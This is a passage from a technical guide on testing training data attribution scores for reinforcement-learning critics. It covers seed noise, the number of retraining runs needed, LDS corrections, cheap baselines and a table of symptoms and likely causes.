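Each shortcut would make a faulty ranking look correct. With logged targets, only removing a has an effect, which matches TracIn's result in the tabular case. With continued training, removing a or b has no effect, because a state that has lost its data gets no more updates. This matches the result from fixed-point influence.

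The analyst should also choose some test items before looking at the scores, because testing only the top-ranked items cannot reveal influential items that were ranked too low. *LoRIF* (2026), which tests attribution for language models, drew 50 of 1,024 training sequences at random before computing any scores.

### Step 2: measure the noise floor

Two critics trained on the same data with different random seeds give different values, so the analyst needs to know how large these differences are before interpreting any effect. The seed should change both the initial parameters and the batch order.

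Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise for every pair of training and test images in two small datasets. They used a t-test to ask whether the true leave-one-out effect differed from zero. The average p-values were:

| Training data | Different initial parameters | Different batch order only |
|---|---|---|
| 150 digit images | 0.331 | 0.025 |
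| 500 photos | 0.692 | 0.487 |

Most single-image effects on the photos were therefore indistinguishable from noise. These figures probably understate the noise, because the test as written treats all 2,500 pairings of 50 models with 50 others as independent, which makes the standard error about seven times too small.

The number of seeds an effect needs follows from a standard formula. Let σ be the standard deviation of V(s) across seeds and Δ the effect of the removal. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level, the analyst needs about

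k = 16(σ/Δ)²

runs with the data and k without it. If ten items are under test, a stricter threshold of 0.5% for each keeps the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%, and the 16 becomes about 27. Suppose a critic values a state at 50, with σ = 2:

| Effect of the removal | Runs on each side, one item | Runs on each side, ten items |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 63 | 107 |
| 0.1 | about 6,300 | about 10,600 |

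When the formula gives fewer than ten runs, about two more are needed, because it slightly underestimates the number required in that range. An effect of 0.1 is plausible for a single transition in a large buffer, and few analysts could do enough runs to confirm it.

Pairing the runs reduces the number needed. *LoRIF* trained the full-data model and the models without one item from the same initial parameters and with the same batch order, and repeated this for 50 seeds, which took 2,550 training runs. If paired values have a correlation of 0.8, the 63 runs in the table fall to 13. With a replay buffer, pairing means replaying the logged batches without the removed transitions. Small differences may still grow over a long run and lower the correlation, so the analyst should measure it.

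The same check works on published results. In the grid-world of Sadek and colleagues, removing the most-attributed cluster lowered the value from 0.307 to 0.287 (standard deviation 0.005 over five seeds), a drop of about nine standard errors. Without another cluster, the value was 0.301 (standard deviation 0.007), a drop of only about two standard errors, which is too small to count as an effect with five seeds.

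The Seaquest results include standard deviations of 0 and 0.000000007. Neural networks trained from different initial parameters would not give such similar results, so the seeds probably did not vary the training, and a spread this small in a deep critic is a reason to check the code.

An average over training runs can also hide an important effect. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, give an example in which removing one training item always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The averages are equal, but someone who retrains once would prefer to remove the first item, and someone who keeps the best of many runs would prefer to remove the second. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* found that in a small regression problem, removing one point barely moved the average prediction but made the runs disagree far more. The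 analyst should report the spread as well as the average.

Panda and colleagues define influence by how easily one can tell models trained with an item from models trained without it. They estimate this from gradient dot products in one training run, and found that their estimates varied much less between seeds than those from influence functions, TracIn or TRAK (which uses randomly projected gradients). But the dot products would treat a critic's targets as fixed, as TracIn does. In the tabular chain, the method would still wrongly give c no influence on V(s₁) with every seed.

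*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) gives an idea of how many models are needed to rank many items. It trained 1,000 models and compared the rankings from separate groups of them. The variation in the scores became negligible at about 500 models per group. These scores measured each item's influence on itself, which is usually easier to detect than its influence on anything else.

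### Step 3: remove groups and compute LDS

Removing a group of records has a larger effect than removing one, with the same noise. Liu and colleagues describe the signal from removing a single record in online reinforcement learning as extremely low, and they used 256 retraining runs to measure such effects even in FrozenLake.

To compute LDS for a critic, the analyst retrains it on random subsets of the data and records its value at a fixed set of states. Analysts usually keep half the data, but this can fail for a critic. Suppose a reward lies 200 transitions from the state in question and the log holds five copies of each transition. A random half loses all five copies of a given transition with probability 1/32, so the whole chain survives in only about one subset in 570. A tabular critic would leave the state at its initial value in nearly every subset, with nothing to rank. Removing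 only 5% of the transitions breaks the chain in fewer than one subset in 10,000. Removing whole trajectories is another option, and the only clean one for critics with Monte Carlo or n-step targets.

Seed noise lowers LDS even for a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that averaging R retraining runs per subset divides the correlation by

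√(1 + λ/R)

where λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. (The result is exact for ordinary correlation and approximate for rank correlation.) They measured λ = 3.43 for an image classifier and 0.19 and 0.39 for two language models. At 3.43, a perfect method would score about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five.

The analyst can correct for this with two runs per subset:

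1. Compute the variance between the two runs of each subset, and average it over the subsets. Suppose this is 4.
2. Compute the variance of the two-run averages across subsets. Suppose this is 3.
3. Subtract the noise that remains in an average of two runs, 4/2 = 2. The variance due to the data is then 1.
4. Multiply the observed correlation by √(3/1). An observed 0.30 becomes 0.52.

The attribution scores must come from different training runs than the ones used to test them. Vary and colleagues matched the accuracy of the usual five-run protocol with between a fifth and half as many runs.

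Liu and colleagues report an LDS of about 0.19 for Ant with 32 runs per subset. By the same formula, if the true LDS were 0.8, the variance between seeds would have to be more than 500 times the variance between subsets for noise to lower it that far.

Using few subsets also biases LDS slightly towards zero. If the true value is 0.5, ten subsets give about 0.46 on average. Vary and colleagues remove this bias with a formula that combines two kinds of rank correlation. With this correction, 32 subsets were as accurate as 96 without it, but they averaged over 2,000 test images. For the value at one state, random error matters much more than bias, and is about 0.1 even with 100 subsets. Averaging over many states helps, though less if their values rise and fall together, as they do along a chain.

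Because LDS averages over random groups, it can be high even if the top few items are wrong. A second test removes the top-ranked examples. *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested its scores this way on language models, removing more and more examples and measuring the drop in accuracy. On one task, its method and a rival differed significantly only once at least 5,000 of the 20,000 examples were gone, so small removals may not show a difference between two methods. For a critic, the analyst should separately remove equal-sized groups of transitions and check that the value falls without the highest-scoring group, rises without the lowest-scoring group, and stays within the noise without a random group.

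### Step 4: compare with cheap baselines

A score is only worth computing if it predicts retraining better than a simple rule. Four rules take almost no computation, and in the chain three of them reproduce the ranking of a more elaborate method for V(s₁):

| Baseline | Top-ranked transitions | Method with the same ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | none in particular | none |
| Nearest neighbours of s₁ in feature space | a | TracIn on a table |
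| Size of the TD error | c and d | fixed-point influence, ignoring sign |
| Size of the reward | c | reward editing |

The baselines also help explain a method's results. If a method's scores correlate strongly with nearest neighbours, it probably finds similar states rather than tracing values back to their source. If most reward sensitivities are similar, the TD error alone does almost as well as fixed-point influence. An experiment with planted rewards, like the one for dropout masks, provides little evidence about a method unless the method beats the reward baseline.

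For LDS, the baseline scores must be signed, so the analyst can use the reward itself, the signed TD error, and the TD error multiplied by the similarity between the two states. No published study appears to compare all four baselines on a bootstrapped deep critic.

### Step 5: vary the discount and the target refresh

At γ = 0 the critic only predicts the next reward, so its labels are fixed and the supervised formulas apply. If scores disagree with retraining at γ = 0, the cause is something other than bootstrapping, such as noise, the optimiser or the Hessian approximation. As γ rises, rewards further away should gain influence. In the chain, deleting c lowers V(s₁) by 0.125 at γ = 0.5, by 0.405 at 0.9 and by 0.49 at 0.99, but the frozen-target score is 0 at every discount.

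Changing how often the target network is copied tests whether the score describes the critic that training actually produced. Over a million updates, copying every 1,000 updates gives 1,000 copies, while copying every 10,000 gives only 100, too few to carry a reward back 200 transitions. At the slower rate, the reward's true influence on a state that far back should almost vanish, apart from effects through shared features, but a fixed-point score would still assign it influence. If the critic has converged at both rates, neither the values nor the scores should change.

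Noise often grows as γ approaches 1, so the analyst has to repeat step 2 at each setting of γ. With 10 runs on the full data and two on each of 50 subsets, one setting takes 110 runs. Five settings take 550 runs, or about 92 hours on one machine at ten minutes per run.

### What a passed test can still miss

Checking only the signs of the scores is a weak test. Random signs are right half the time, and more often if the test favours one sign, as the test for dropout masks can.

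A match between scores and retrained values shows that the scores predict the critic's estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose removing a group raises V(s) from 50 to 55, as its scores predicted, but the average discounted return from s under the same policy is still 48. The attribution is correct, but the group was keeping the critic closer to the truth, so deleting it as harmful would be a mistake. Critics that take the maximum of several noisy estimates tend to overestimate in this way, and critics whose training data is missing records of bad outcomes may too. The analyst should therefore run the policy from s and compare the average return with each retrained value. If returns have a standard deviation of 20, averaging 100 episodes gives a standard error of 2. Without a simulator, held-out episodes from the same policy can be used instead.

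Higher returns after filtering show that a score is useful, but a useful score need not be accurate. On Ant, Liu and colleagues tried discarding from 5% to 100% of the records scored as harmful, and every rate did much better than no filtering, so the gain there did not depend on a precise ranking.

Agreement on the agent's actions says even less about the critic, since adding 20 to every Q-value changes no action.

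### Symptoms and likely causes

For gradient tracing, when the errors occur during training can help identify their cause. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* found that using the formula for an optimiser other than the one used in training caused a larger share of the error at low learning rates and for items used late in training. Errors confined to items' early uses in training are more likely to come from the first-order approximation.

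| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| All scores near zero | The critic fits its targets exactly, or the method treats the targets as fixed labels | Reward sensitivities; the effect of deleting one transition and retraining |
| All credit on the last update, or on transitions that leave the state in question | Fixed targets, or a backward window with too few target copies | Add the target-network term and lengthen the window; credit on the last update can be correct where the target is a plain reward |
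| Huge scores | C close to singular, leverage near 1, or TracIn summed over a long run | Smallest singular values of C; leverage; whether scores double when training runs twice as long |
| Rankings that change with the seed | Effects below the noise floor, near ties between actions, or scores from a single run | Seed variation; larger groups; scores averaged over several critics |
| Scores match retraining at γ = 0 but not at higher discounts | A missing bootstrapping term, often because of a stop-gradient | Whether the code differentiates through the target |
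| A decisive positive reward gets a negative score | Shared features or the output bias | The same score on a critic with frozen features, against retraining |
| LDS near zero although single deletions match | Subsets that cut the chain to the reward, or seed noise | Smaller removals or whole trajectories; a second run per subset |
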